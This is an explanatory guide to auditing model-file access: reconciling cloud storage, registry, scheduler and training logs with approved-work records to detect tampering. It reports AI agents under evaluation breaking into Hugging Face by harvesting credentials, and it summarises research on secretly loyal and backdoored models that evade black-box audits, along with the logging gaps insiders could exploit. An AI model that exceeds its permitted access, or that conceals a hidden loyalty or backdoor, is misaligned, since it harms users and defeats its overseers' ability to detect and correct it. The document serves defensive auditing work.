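# Auditing access to AI model files: matching storage and training logs to authorised work

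## How a model can be changed without permission, and what records can show

A developer stores an AI model as a set of files. Storage systems log who read or wrote each file, and the schedulers that run computing clusters log which training jobs ran, when, and under whose identity. Auditing access to model files means comparing those logs with the work the developer approved, to find models that someone altered without permission. An *access event* is a logged read, write, copy, rename or deletion of a model file. An *authorised-work record* states who approved a task, which identity may do it, and which files that identity may read and write. An access event or training job that no such record accounts for is an *unexplained event*, and the auditor has to find out why it happened.

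Changing a model without permission breaches its integrity. Information security conventionally has three goals: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (systems keep running). Stealing a copy of a model breaches confidentiality but doesn't change the model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity for AI systems as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise outputs or behaviour, and they argue that it gets too little attention. Companies already care about availability because outages cost money. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting models against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering.

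### From training cluster to service

Suppose a model, M, has 32 billion *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they fill about 64 gigabytes. A researcher submits a *training job*, one scheduled run of training code on a cluster. The job adjusts the weights and at intervals writes a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of them, often with the data needed to resume after a crash. Normally only the job's own service account (an identity belonging to a program, not a person) writes checkpoints, and researchers and evaluation programs read them.

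The next stage is fine-tuning, in which another job reads a checkpoint, trains it further on a smaller and more selective dataset, and writes new weights. Sometimes the job instead writes an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when engineers load it with the model or merge it in. Several smaller files accompany the weights. The tokenizer defines how to split text into the units the model processes. The configuration holds settings, such as which adapter to load. The system prompt contains the instructions that the service puts before every conversation. Engineers and product staff edit the configuration and the prompt by hand, ideally with the same review as any other code. All these files are *model artifacts*, a term for any stored file that determines how a model behaves.

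The *model registry* is the catalogue that links each version name to particular stored files. In *promotion*, a release engineer makes a stored model the version that staff or customers use, and from then on the serving machines read its files every time they start up. A model's *lineage* is the recorded chain of files, data, code and jobs that produced it.

A well-kept registry also holds a *hash* for each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any length. Recomputing the hash of an unchanged file gives the same value, while changing even one bit of the file in practice gives a different one. The hash doesn't show how large the change was, so altering one weight out of 32 billion and replacing the entire model both appear only as a mismatch.

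### Four kinds of change

The most direct way to change a model is to replace the approved file. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate weights. The storage log should then contain a write, or a copy and a rename, at a location that nobody had reason to touch after release, and a new hash of the file will not match the one in the registry. The training logs may contain no record of the poisoned model, because the adversary may have trained it on someone else's machines. File size may not reveal the swap either, since the new file can be exactly as large as the old one. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers sign checkpoints cryptographically and periodically check that the model in service still matches its reference hash. Someone who can write to both the file and the registry can defeat the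 hash check by replacing the reference hash too.

They worry less about direct edits to the numbers in a file. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the loss, the error measure that developers log with each checkpoint. Both edits are detectable because they damage the model. A careful fine-tune can leave general performance almost unchanged, so it may not be detectable in the same way.

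Someone can also leave the approved file alone, fine-tune a copy, and get the result promoted as the next version. Every hash check then passes, because the registry holds the altered file's own hash. The traces are a read of the original checkpoint, a training job, a new file and a registry entry. Each is ordinary, so the auditor needs to look for a training job that no authorised-work record covers. If the fine-tuning happened on outside hardware, the logs won't show the job either, and the auditor will find a large file with no recorded source. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise any production deployment and someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. They also want logs of who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave.

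Interference inside an approved run is the hardest case for an access audit. An insider who interferes with training (ByteDance dismissed an intern over this in 2024) can change the data, the code or a setting, and the approved job will still write the expected files at the expected times under its approved identity. The access events on model artifacts may all look normal. Any traces will be upstream, in a dataset edit, a code change or a restart with different settings. Hashes help little during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change constantly and there is no stable reference to check against. They suggest training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, or a stored record of each step with its weights, gradients, random seeds and data. Both ideas need more research, because training is not currently deterministic and they expect such detailed records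 to create major storage bottlenecks.

Some poisoning leaves no trace in the developer's access logs because the attacker never accesses the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider can put such documents on the public web and wait for the developer to collect them. Fine-tuning data mostly come from private sources, so poisoning them usually requires inside access, which makes the dataset's access log as relevant as the model's.

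The remaining kind of change is an edit to a small file, such as a system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then gave responses that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the modification unauthorised in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*. The company also admitted that the change had circumvented its code review for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

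An edit like that should leave an entry in the file's version history and a record of the new text being deployed. It involves no training job and no write to the weights, so their hash stays valid. xAI could date the change to within minutes, which suggests that the edit was recorded and that review was the control that failed. Banerjee and Aarne mention a worse case, in which a swapped system prompt contains the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. An auditor who reads only the prompt might then notice only an odd phrase.

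### Who makes the change

In this kind of audit, an *insider* is a person or AI agent who commits a harmful act using access that the developer legitimately granted. A clear example is an employee on a training team who routinely reads and writes model artifacts and knows where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely to attempt an integrity attack and insiders as moderately likely. There is some overlap between the two groups because an intelligence service can recruit a developer's staff.

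Harmful changes by executives are especially hard to detect. Executives often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the review. A harmful change may therefore have an authorised-work record that is in order, so matching it against the logs would reveal no discrepancy. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leadership among the most worrying actors for similar reasons. It also predicts that several states will have covert insiders at leading AI companies by the time those companies automate AI research.

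In a log, an intruder with stolen credentials looks much the same as an insider, because the entry carries the name of the credentials' rightful owner. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public, found that an AI agent system had intruded in this way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents ran code through a malicious dataset, harvested cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) then acknowledged that the agents were its own models, which were under evaluation at the time.

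Investigators had to correlate two sets of logs to reconstruct the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. They used the agent's logs, from a code sandbox it had used, and Hugging Face's platform logs. They recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, or some 160 an hour, according to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

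The case also illustrates the difference between theft and tampering. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings are limited, since the intruder could have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped.

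Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, since an agent that helps to train its successor could tamper with the new model. They judged that current models probably lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness for an integrity attack. The Hugging Face intrusion makes their judgement about agency less reliable, although nobody has reported that the agents tried to alter a model.

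### Why the model alone is not enough

Suppose the storage log shows that an engineer's account wrote 64 gigabytes to M's released weights at 2:10 a.m. The engineer may have restored a backup after a disk fault, converted the file to a format that loads faster, or replaced the weights with ones from a private fine-tune. The log entry could be the same in all three cases. A hash check can identify the restored backup, because it matches the reference, but it cannot distinguish the conversion from the fine-tune, even though the conversion does not change M's behaviour and the fine-tune may. The central limit of the method is that logs show that an action happened, but seldom how it affected the model's behaviour.

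Testing the model, without using the logs, would often be enough to detect crude sabotage, because benchmark scores fall. A *secret loyalty* is harder to detect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the *principal*, without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. In January 2026, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from the group Forethought, still supposed that black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs, could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day.

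A few months later, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested something close to that in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage extreme, harmful actions in favour of one politician, but only when the user already showed extremist intent. The 60,237 synthetic training conversations included near misses, which lacked that intent or named a different politician, to train the model to refuse in those cases. A penalty during training kept its answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's.

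The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met all the required conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extremist intent and at most 1% of those about another politician. On ordinary chat, their predictions barely differed from the original model's.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. They used five scripted techniques, from asking outright to starting the model's answer for it, and collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level. They also ran Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model, 20 times for each model at each level.

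| What the auditor knows | Detection by scripted techniques | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| What activates this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The principal, but not what activates the loyalty | 0–17%, by technique and model | Scores close to those of untrained models |
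| Both | 18% (7-billion model) | Loyalty appeared in 40–50% |

Even the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the same Petri conversations before any loyalty training, so a hit means little without a comparison. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could test every plausible pairing of principal and activating condition. However, testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. An access audit doesn't require the auditor to guess whom the model serves.

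Someone can sometimes plant a hidden behaviour with little training. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor, in which a set phrase produces a set reply, and it worked every time after 896 examples. A job that small is easy to overlook in a busy cluster's records.

*White-box* methods, which read a model's weights and internal activity, may do better. Lamerton and Roger did not try them but encourage others to, and Banerjee and Aarne think they can often find backdoors that black-box testing misses. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models that researchers deliberately altered by narrow fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how readily the methods expose the planted behaviour depends strongly on how the researchers trained the model.

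Reading the training data did work. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of a benign dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mix. The loyalty survived, appearing in 55% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it, and the scripted techniques almost never found it. They then had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mix for concern from 1 to 5. In the first mix, seven conversations got a 5, and five of those were poisoned. In the other two, the counts were three out of five and one out of three. These counts are tiny, and they measure only how many of the top ratings were right. The three samples would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so at a rough guess more than half didn't get the top rating. That may not matter much to an auditor because, as Lamerton and Roger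 argue, a single example of a model coaching someone in political violence is reason enough to investigate.

To read the training data, an auditor has to know which dataset went into which job and which job wrote the file now in service. This information, called lineage, comes from the logs. The poison in this experiment was also blatant. Lamerton and Roger warn that recent techniques can hide a trait in training data that look innocuous, so a reviewer with complete lineage and the right dataset might still see nothing wrong.

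## Choosing which storage and training logs to keep

Developers can't log past reads of a checkpoint, so they have to decide what to record before anyone suspects a change. Keeping the default settings is often a bad decision. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the defaults record who created a storage area but not who read or overwrote the files in it.

*Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's guide from IBM's attack-simulation team X-Force Red, describes the infrastructure that produces the records. Researchers run training code from notebooks (documents whose code can be run piece by piece), usually keep the code in a separate source-code system, and do the computation on rented cloud machines. Someone who fine-tunes M and gets the result promoted will use most of these, as well as file storage and the model registry, and each may have its own log.

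### Cloud storage logs

Cloud customers mostly keep large files in object storage, where programs read and write files, called objects, by sending web requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an object storage service called S3, which groups objects into buckets. Two logs can record requests to a bucket: CloudTrail, AWS's audit log for a customer's whole account, and the server access log, which covers a single bucket.

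CloudTrail separates management events, such as creating a bucket, from data events, which are operations on the objects inside, such as reading or overwriting M's weights. CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default, and AWS charges extra for them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. But AWS advises customers in its security guidance, *WKLD.07*, to log them for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, which surely includes model weights.

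AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* compares the two logs. These are the differences that matter most to an auditor:

| | CloudTrail data events | Server access log |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off; extra charge | Off until the customer enables it; free delivery to a bucket |
| Delivery | About 5 minutes, not guaranteed | Usually within a few hours |
| Completeness | Omits requests with invalid credentials | Best effort: entries may be late, duplicated or missing |
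| Size of the object | No | Yes |
| Bytes transferred | For some operations, such as reads | Yes |
| Automatic archiving and deletion | No | Yes |
| Can cover selected folders only | Yes | No |
| Built-in check that log files are unaltered | Yes | No |

An auditor can't use the server access log to prove that nobody touched a file. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log may omit requests, although this is rare. AWS's billing reports may count requests that the log lacks, so comparing the totals gives a rough idea of how many are missing. The log may also contain only some of the requests from the first hour after a customer switches it on.

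AWS recommends CloudTrail for recording operations on objects, but the server access log records some events that CloudTrail misses. For example, S3 customers can set lifecycle rules that archive or delete objects automatically. Suppose an insider replaces M's weights and adds a rule that deletes old versions after a day. CloudTrail can record the new rule, but only the server access log records the deletions. These remove the original weights, which the auditor would want to compare with the replacement. Neither log records requests refused by a private network endpoint's access policy, so an auditor can't count on seeing every failed attempt.

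CloudTrail gives more detail about identity than the server access log. AWS lists the user, the session, the source address, whether the user passed multi-factor authentication, and any chain of roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. CloudTrail records the time when a request finished, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, while the server access log records the time when it arrived, so a slow upload can have a different time in each log.

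A CloudTrail configuration, called a trail, can miss some access to M. A trail for one region misses requests for a copy of M in another region's bucket. If a contractor's account owns the copy, the developer's trail records only requests made from the developer's own account. Disk snapshots are a separate category of data event, so someone could read a snapshot of a disk containing M without causing any S3 event. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* states that if CloudTrail can't reach the destination for its log files, it tries to redeliver them for 30 days. If nobody notices the problem in that time, the developer will probably lose part of the record.

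Other clouds and storage systems that developers run themselves have their own defaults and delays. One such system is WEKA, which has an S3-compatible interface. The audit events in WEKA's *Example how to use S3 audit events for tracking and security* include the operation, bucket, object, result, time and client program. On any system, the most reliable check is to read, overwrite, copy and delete a dummy weights file by every route that staff use, wait a day, and look for the log entries.

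### File-access logs on individual machines

Once a machine has downloaded a file, the object-storage log records nothing further about that copy. On Linux, an administrator can use the audit service auditd to record each time a program opens a chosen file or anything in a chosen directory. A 2020 post in the *Machine Learning Attack Series* on the security blog Embrace The Red demonstrated this on the model file of a small image classifier. At first auditd had no rules, so it was not watching the file. The blogger added a rule covering reads and writes, then copied the file. The resulting entry gave the time to the millisecond, the path, the copying program, the login session and the account name, "ubuntu".

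That is the standard account on many cloud machines, so the entry identifies a person only if another record shows who opened the session. The entry also records that a program opened the file for reading, but not how many bytes the program read. The rule printed in the post misspells the directory name, and the same mistake on a production machine could leave the weights unmonitored. Administrators should test every rule by opening the file on purpose.

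Each machine runs its own auditd. If fifty machines share a network disk, a rule on one of them records only that machine's accesses, so all fifty need the rule. They should also send their log entries promptly to another system, because someone with administrator rights could delete the local copies.

### Registry logs

Someone can change the model in service without overwriting any weights by pointing a registry entry at different files. Registries often have movable labels, such as "latest", that programs use to find the current version. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who uses stolen registry credentials to publish a poisoned model under the "latest" label, which the service then loads at its next restart.

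They propose logging every upload and label change, with an alert for any that doesn't come from the automated release pipeline's account. Like Banerjee and Aarne, they want signature and hash checks. They would run these before the service loads a model, and would also confirm that the model came from a successful build on a trusted machine. They would look for promotions of models not meant for production, downloads too large to be routine lookups, unauthorised writes to model files, and changes to system prompts without an approval record. They also propose scoring each update by how far it moves the weights, since an unusually large or localised shift may indicate a backdoor. Approved fine-tunes move the weights too, so the score would be hard to interpret without earlier updates of the same kind for comparison.

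This position paper does not cover attacks during training, and the checks it proposes have yet to be built and tested. The upload alert works against people who bypass the pipeline, but if an insider gets the pipeline to publish an altered file, the log entry will show the expected account name. The registry log therefore needs to record who started the release, who approved it, and the file's old and new hashes.

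Combining registry and storage logs can reveal more than either one alone. Hawkins provides queries for Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML, which are cloud services for training and managing models. His SageMaker query for tampering looks for one identity at one network address that does all of the following within 24 hours:

- lists the available models
- requests a model's description
- checks whether the bucket keeps old versions of its objects
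- downloads an object
- uploads an object

The query for theft is the same but leaves out the upload. On Azure, Hawkins joins the storage log to records of model and datastore lookups and again searches for downloads and uploads. Another SageMaker query searches for someone who creates a start-up configuration for notebooks, then updates, stops and restarts a notebook machine.

Hawkins demonstrates that the queries find his own simulated attacks. But they depend on an intruder having to look around first, so they could miss an insider who already knows where M's weights are and goes straight to the upload. A release engineer might also do all five things during a normal update. The SageMaker queries for theft and tampering both need records of object reads, which CloudTrail does not log by default.

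### Training logs

A job scheduler such as Slurm assigns training jobs to machines and records how those machines are used. For an audit, each job's record should include who submitted it, when it started and ended, which machines it used, the exact command, and the version of the code. Clusters keep these records largely to share out machine time, so an auditor should check that they include the command and code version. Zhang and colleagues also propose checking the signer of each fine-tuning job against a list of trusted identities, and the job's settings against approved policy.

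Many clusters run jobs in containers, which package a program with the software it needs. A platform such as Kubernetes starts and stops the containers, and its audit log can record who asked to start or change a container or open a command line inside it. Opening a command line deserves particular attention because it may let someone run other code under an approved job's identity. The audit log may record that someone opened a command line but not which commands they typed.

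Experiment trackers record what training code sends them, such as settings, dataset names and error measures. These records help the auditor reconstruct lineage, but code that sends nothing leaves no entry, and code can be written to send false settings. A scheduled job without a tracker entry is therefore worth checking. For MLflow, a widely used tracker that also has a registry, Hawkins recommends starting the server with logging options that save web requests to a file. He then checks that file for model searches, artifact downloads and the name of his own attack tool. An attacker can avoid the check for the tool's name by changing the name it sends.

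Monitoring software can sample the load, memory use and power of accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation. These measurements can expose training that bypassed the scheduler. If eight accelerators ran near full load from 3:00 to 3:40 a.m. with no scheduled job, someone has to explain why. An unauthorised job that runs inside a long approved one is harder to spot because the load is already high. Training the simple backdoor that Lamerton and Roger made with 896 examples would probably take only minutes on one accelerator, and such a short run could disappear in an hourly average.

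The next table lists the logs other than cloud storage logs. Their defaults and delays depend heavily on the product and how the operator configured it, so an auditor has to determine them for each installation.

| Log | What creates an entry | Fields to keep | Default and delivery | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | A program opens a watched file | Login identity, session, program, path, time | Needs rules; local until forwarded | Accesses from other machines |
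| Registry | Upload, label change or promotion | Person, approver, version, old and new hash | Check each product | Files replaced without a registry change |
| Job scheduler | Submission, start or end of a job | Submitter, command, code version, machines, times | Check each cluster | Training outside the scheduler |
| Container platform | Request to start, change or enter a container | Requester, container image, attached storage, time | Check each cluster | Commands inside the container |
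| Experiment tracker | Report from training code, or a user's request | Run, settings, dataset, output file, source address | MLflow needs extra options for its request log | Code that doesn't report, or reports falsely |
| Accelerator measurements | Sample at a set interval | Machine, device, load, memory, time | Check interval and averaging | What the device computed |

Any of these logs can be incomplete even when it is switched on. The auditor can check for gaps by comparing sources, such as accelerator load with scheduled jobs, or new files in storage with the jobs that should have written them.

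### Shared accounts, local copies and changes in memory

Suppose every training job on a cluster reads storage through one service account, called trainer. The storage log shows trainer reading M's checkpoint from machine 17's address at 2:10 a.m. If the scheduler's records show one job on that machine at the time, the auditor can look up who submitted it. If they show two, either job could have read the checkpoint. If someone copied trainer's credentials into a notebook, there may be no matching job, and anyone with access to those credentials could have read the checkpoint.

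Roles cause the same difficulty. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* gives a sample entry in which the requester is DataAnalystRole, a role that any number of analysts might use. CloudTrail's record of role chains helps if people log in under their own names before taking on the role. For training jobs, it is better to issue short-lived credentials to each job and put the job number in the session name. Each storage entry can then be traced to a single job, even when several jobs share a machine.

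Object-storage logs also don't record reads from local copies. A serving machine may download M's weights once, keep them on its own disk and load them from there at every restart for three months, but the log will contain only the original download. On a training cluster, one job might copy a checkpoint to a shared disk from which fifty others read it, and the log would then show one reader instead of fifty-one.

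Unlogged writes to those copies are more dangerous than unlogged reads. An administrator who replaces the weights on a serving machine changes the model that customers use, but the registered file and its hash stay the same. auditd can record the replacement if its rules cover the directory that holds the machine's copy. The hash check that Zhang and colleagues propose would also detect it at the next restart, if the program hashes the local copy rather than the file in the registry.

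Changes made in memory are even harder to detect. During training, the weights are in accelerator memory and reach storage only when the job saves a checkpoint. Someone could add a few lines to the training code that alter the weights just before a save. As with other interference inside an approved run, the storage log would look normal, and the evidence would be in the source-code history or the container image (the packaged software from which a container starts). Without a record of the exact code version and image, the auditor doesn't know which code to read.

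An administrator could also alter a model after a serving machine has loaded it. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for debugging tools that attach to the serving program's memory, and for unexpected changes to the settings that determine which model file or library it loads. These checks wouldn't detect a serving program that an engineer had modified to alter the weights, because the added code already runs inside the process and doesn't have to attach to it. The altered weights also disappear when the program restarts, so an investigator has to copy the memory before then to examine them.

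### Logging every read, or only writes and promotions

CloudTrail can record reads, writes or both. Logging only writes covers overwritten weights, new checkpoints and deleted checkpoints, and a registry log adds promotions. Logging only writes may be enough for system prompts and configuration files, since reading them doesn't change the model.

Logs that omit reads of model weights miss a step that comes before many kinds of tampering. If someone copies M's checkpoint to outside hardware, fine-tunes it there and uploads the result weeks later, the read may be the only event in the developer's logs that connects the new file to M. The auditor can also use the read to work out when the fine-tuning could have begun and which account to examine.

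Reads generate far more log entries than promotions do. A program that fetches a 64-gigabyte file in 64-megabyte pieces makes 1,000 requests, so if 200 serving machines restart after a promotion and each fetches the file, they generate 200,000 read entries. The promotion itself may add only a few entries to the registry log.

A reasonable compromise is to log writes to all artifact storage, and reads on the folders that contain released weights and the checkpoints staff fine-tune from. CloudTrail can do this because its filters select events by object, operation and identity. The cheaper server access log can cover the remaining reads, as long as the auditor treats it as incomplete.

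If a developer filters out the serving machines' account, anyone who obtains that account's credentials can copy M without appearing in CloudTrail. Excluding the account saves money because it makes most of the reads, but it is safer to log those reads and delete the records sooner, or to exclude the account only for files that are already public.

### How long to keep the logs

Suppose a training job wrote a checkpoint in May 2025, a fine-tune of that checkpoint produced model M in August 2025, and the company promoted M in October 2025. In October 2026, staff notice M steering customers towards one supplier. The events worth examining are now 12 to 17 months old, and edits to the training data may be older. CloudTrail's built-in history doesn't help, because it covers only management events from the last 90 days.

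A rule that deletes entries after a year would already have removed those for the fine-tune and everything before it. It makes more sense to start the retention period when the last model descended from a file leaves service. If M stays in service until the end of 2027 and the developer wants another year to investigate problems, it has to keep the entries from May 2025 until the end of 2028, more than three and a half years. Adapters and later fine-tunes of M also count as descendants, so the developer needs lineage records to work out when it can safely delete a log.

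AWS customers can keep a trail's log files for as long as they like, but a lifecycle rule on the bucket may delete them sooner. According to AWS, CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store, keeps events for up to 3,653 days (about ten years) or 2,557 days (about seven), depending on the pricing plan. The cloud-services vendor CloudKeeper reports that CloudTrail Lake has been closed to new customers since 31 May 2026. If that is right, a developer starting now has to keep the log files and search them with other tools.

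The developer can keep some logs for less time than others. Records of writes, promotions, jobs, code versions and hashes take up little space, so there is little reason to delete them early. Read logs take up more space: at one kilobyte per entry, ten million reads a day fill 3.65 terabytes a year before compression, about as much as 57 copies of M. After 18 months, say, the developer could replace individual read entries with daily totals for each identity, object and source address. An auditor could still find the first day an account read M's checkpoint, but not the time or the session.

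The records needed to interpret a log have to be kept as long as the log. These include records of who had each account, which machine had each network address, and which version each hash belonged to. Companies reassign addresses and delete the accounts of people who leave. Without the old assignments, an auditor in 2028 may be unable to identify the person behind a 2025 entry that gives only a role and an address.

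## Recording which work was authorised

A storage system decides whether to allow a request by checking the requester's permissions. Osei, a researcher who fine-tunes M, needs permission to read its weights and may keep that permission for years. If Osei reads the weights on Tuesday for an approved job and on Sunday to copy them to a private machine, the log will contain two successful, permitted reads, with no reason given for either. The log may also include refused requests, but an insider seldom needs to make a request that would be refused.

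Official US definitions of insider risk assume this kind of access and, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), cover accidental as well as deliberate harm. To tell Tuesday's read from Sunday's, the auditor must check both against the authorised-work records. Honest staff sometimes work without an authorisation record, so a missing one is a reason to ask Osei about it but doesn't prove harm.

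### A minimal record

The record has to be specific enough for a stranger to decide, a year later, whether a particular job was the one the approver had in mind. Here is an invented example, record AW-310, for a fine-tune of M:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make M more accurate on customers' questions about refunds |
| Approver | L. Brandt, head of post-training, 3 March 2026, 16:20 UTC |
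| Person or agent responsible | J. Osei, researcher; no agent involved |
| Job identity | Job 48213, running under its own credential |
| Code version | Commit 7c1e09 of the fine-tuning code, and the container image's hash |
| Input files | M version 3 and dataset refunds-7, each with its hash |
| Permitted output location | The folder checkpoints/ft-48213 only |
| Time window | 4 March 2026, 08:00 to 20:00 UTC |
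| Expected compute | 133 accelerator-hours; limit 160 |

The record includes input hashes because someone could edit refunds-7 after Brandt approves it without changing its name. Nobody can know the output's hash before training, so the record gives the output's location instead, and the training system adds the hash when the job ends.

The compute estimate uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). If refunds-7 has 500 million tokens and the job goes through it twice, the total is 6 × 32 billion weights × 1 billion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 133 hours, so 64 of them would need just over two hours.

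This estimate can expose a second full-size run hidden in the job, but not a small addition. Lamerton and Roger used 60,237 conversations to train a secret loyalty into a model. At 500 tokens each, one pass through those conversations would add about 3% to Osei's job, which is less than the 20% the limit allows.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a longer list of facts to record about a training run. It adds the rules for sampling the data, the software libraries, the training settings and random seeds, the type of accelerator, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training log. These would help anyone repeat the run. But the list doesn't include the run's purpose or who approved it, so an insider could fill in every item truthfully for a private fine-tune.

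### Ways to produce the record

The simplest method is a ticket in which Osei describes the task and Brandt approves it. Tickets work well for recording the purpose and the approver, neither of which can be determined automatically, but poorly for everything else. People paste the wrong hash, or write "fine-tune M on the refund data" and leave the auditor to guess which of seven versions they meant.

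A manifest avoids those errors. When Osei submits the job, the scheduler's software reads the code version, container image and input hashes and writes them to a file. It does this for anyone allowed to submit jobs, so a manifest without an approval shows only that someone ran a job. The manifest can also be incomplete, since training code may fetch a file that the submission didn't declare. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites work that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects, and warns that dependency information is often wrong. Blocking the job's access to undeclared files is safer than trusting the declaration.

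Developers can also tie access to a stated reason. Osei, who has no standing permission to read M, requests access with the record number and receives a credential that works on two files for twelve hours. Sunday's read then fails, or Osei at least has to invent a reason and put it in writing. Of these methods, only this one prevents some unauthorised access as well as documenting it. It depends on approvers reading the reasons, and an approver who gets fifty requests a day will probably stop. The credential also can't control what Osei does with the files once a program has read them.

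Finally, the training system can sign a statement of what it did. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Software developers already have tools for this. The in-toto framework links signed records of successive steps, and Sigstore makes signing and checking routine. SLSA defines grades for how far to trust a record of how a file was built.

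Koch (2026) points out in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that a valid signed approval may refer to an earlier version of the file or the policy. He proposes giving each source of evidence a fixed list of properties it can establish, and rejecting any claim outside the list. Records from a training system could then be used as evidence of hashes and start times, but never of Brandt's approval, which has to come from a system that Brandt logged in to.

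The best arrangement is probably a combination, which would require Osei to type perhaps two sentences. The ticket supplies the purpose and approver, the scheduler fills in the technical fields and rejects any job that doesn't match them, the credential expires with the time window, and the training system signs the result.

### AIBoMGen

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that automatically produces signed records. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a web interface, and cannot run other code or open a command line on the training machine. A worker program downloads the inputs, trains the model in a container, and logs the software environment and the resources used. It then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs an in-toto record of them. From this it generates and signs an *AI bill of materials*, a structured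 list of everything that went into the model. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the signatures and compare one or all of the stored files with the recorded hashes.

Generating the bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. This added about 3% to the shortest jobs and under 0.2% to the longest. The tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and M's files are far larger than any used in the tests. Hashing 64 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second would take about a minute, which is still only about 1% of a two-hour job.

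The main drawback is that the platform limits users to pre-approved workflows for classification and regression, built with the TensorFlow library. Researchers who train language models change their training code constantly, so they couldn't use the platform as it stands. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and suggest that processors with hardware isolation might eventually let users run their own code without losing the guarantees.

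A valid signature shows that someone with the platform's key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the data were harmless, and Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass. It also doesn't show that the record is accurate. A user who escaped from the container could falsify the record, and because one key signs everything, anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model. At an AI developer, the engineers who run such a platform are also potential insider threats.

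The signature also doesn't show that anyone approved the job, because the platform signs a record for every job an account holder submits. The signed records cover training but not deployment, and the platform can't yet link the records of successive jobs into a lineage.

An accurate list of datasets does not show how the job used them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible, from cryptographic proofs of training, which can establish which data batches and updates the job used.

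### Approving a promotion

A promotion should have a stricter record than a training job because it changes what customers use. Promotions are also much rarer, so it is practical for a developer to have several people approve each one. Banerjee and Aarne want to require the same multi-person approval for edits to training datasets and updates to the filters that screen them, but they warn that many of their proposed security measures reduce productivity and that companies resist them for that reason.

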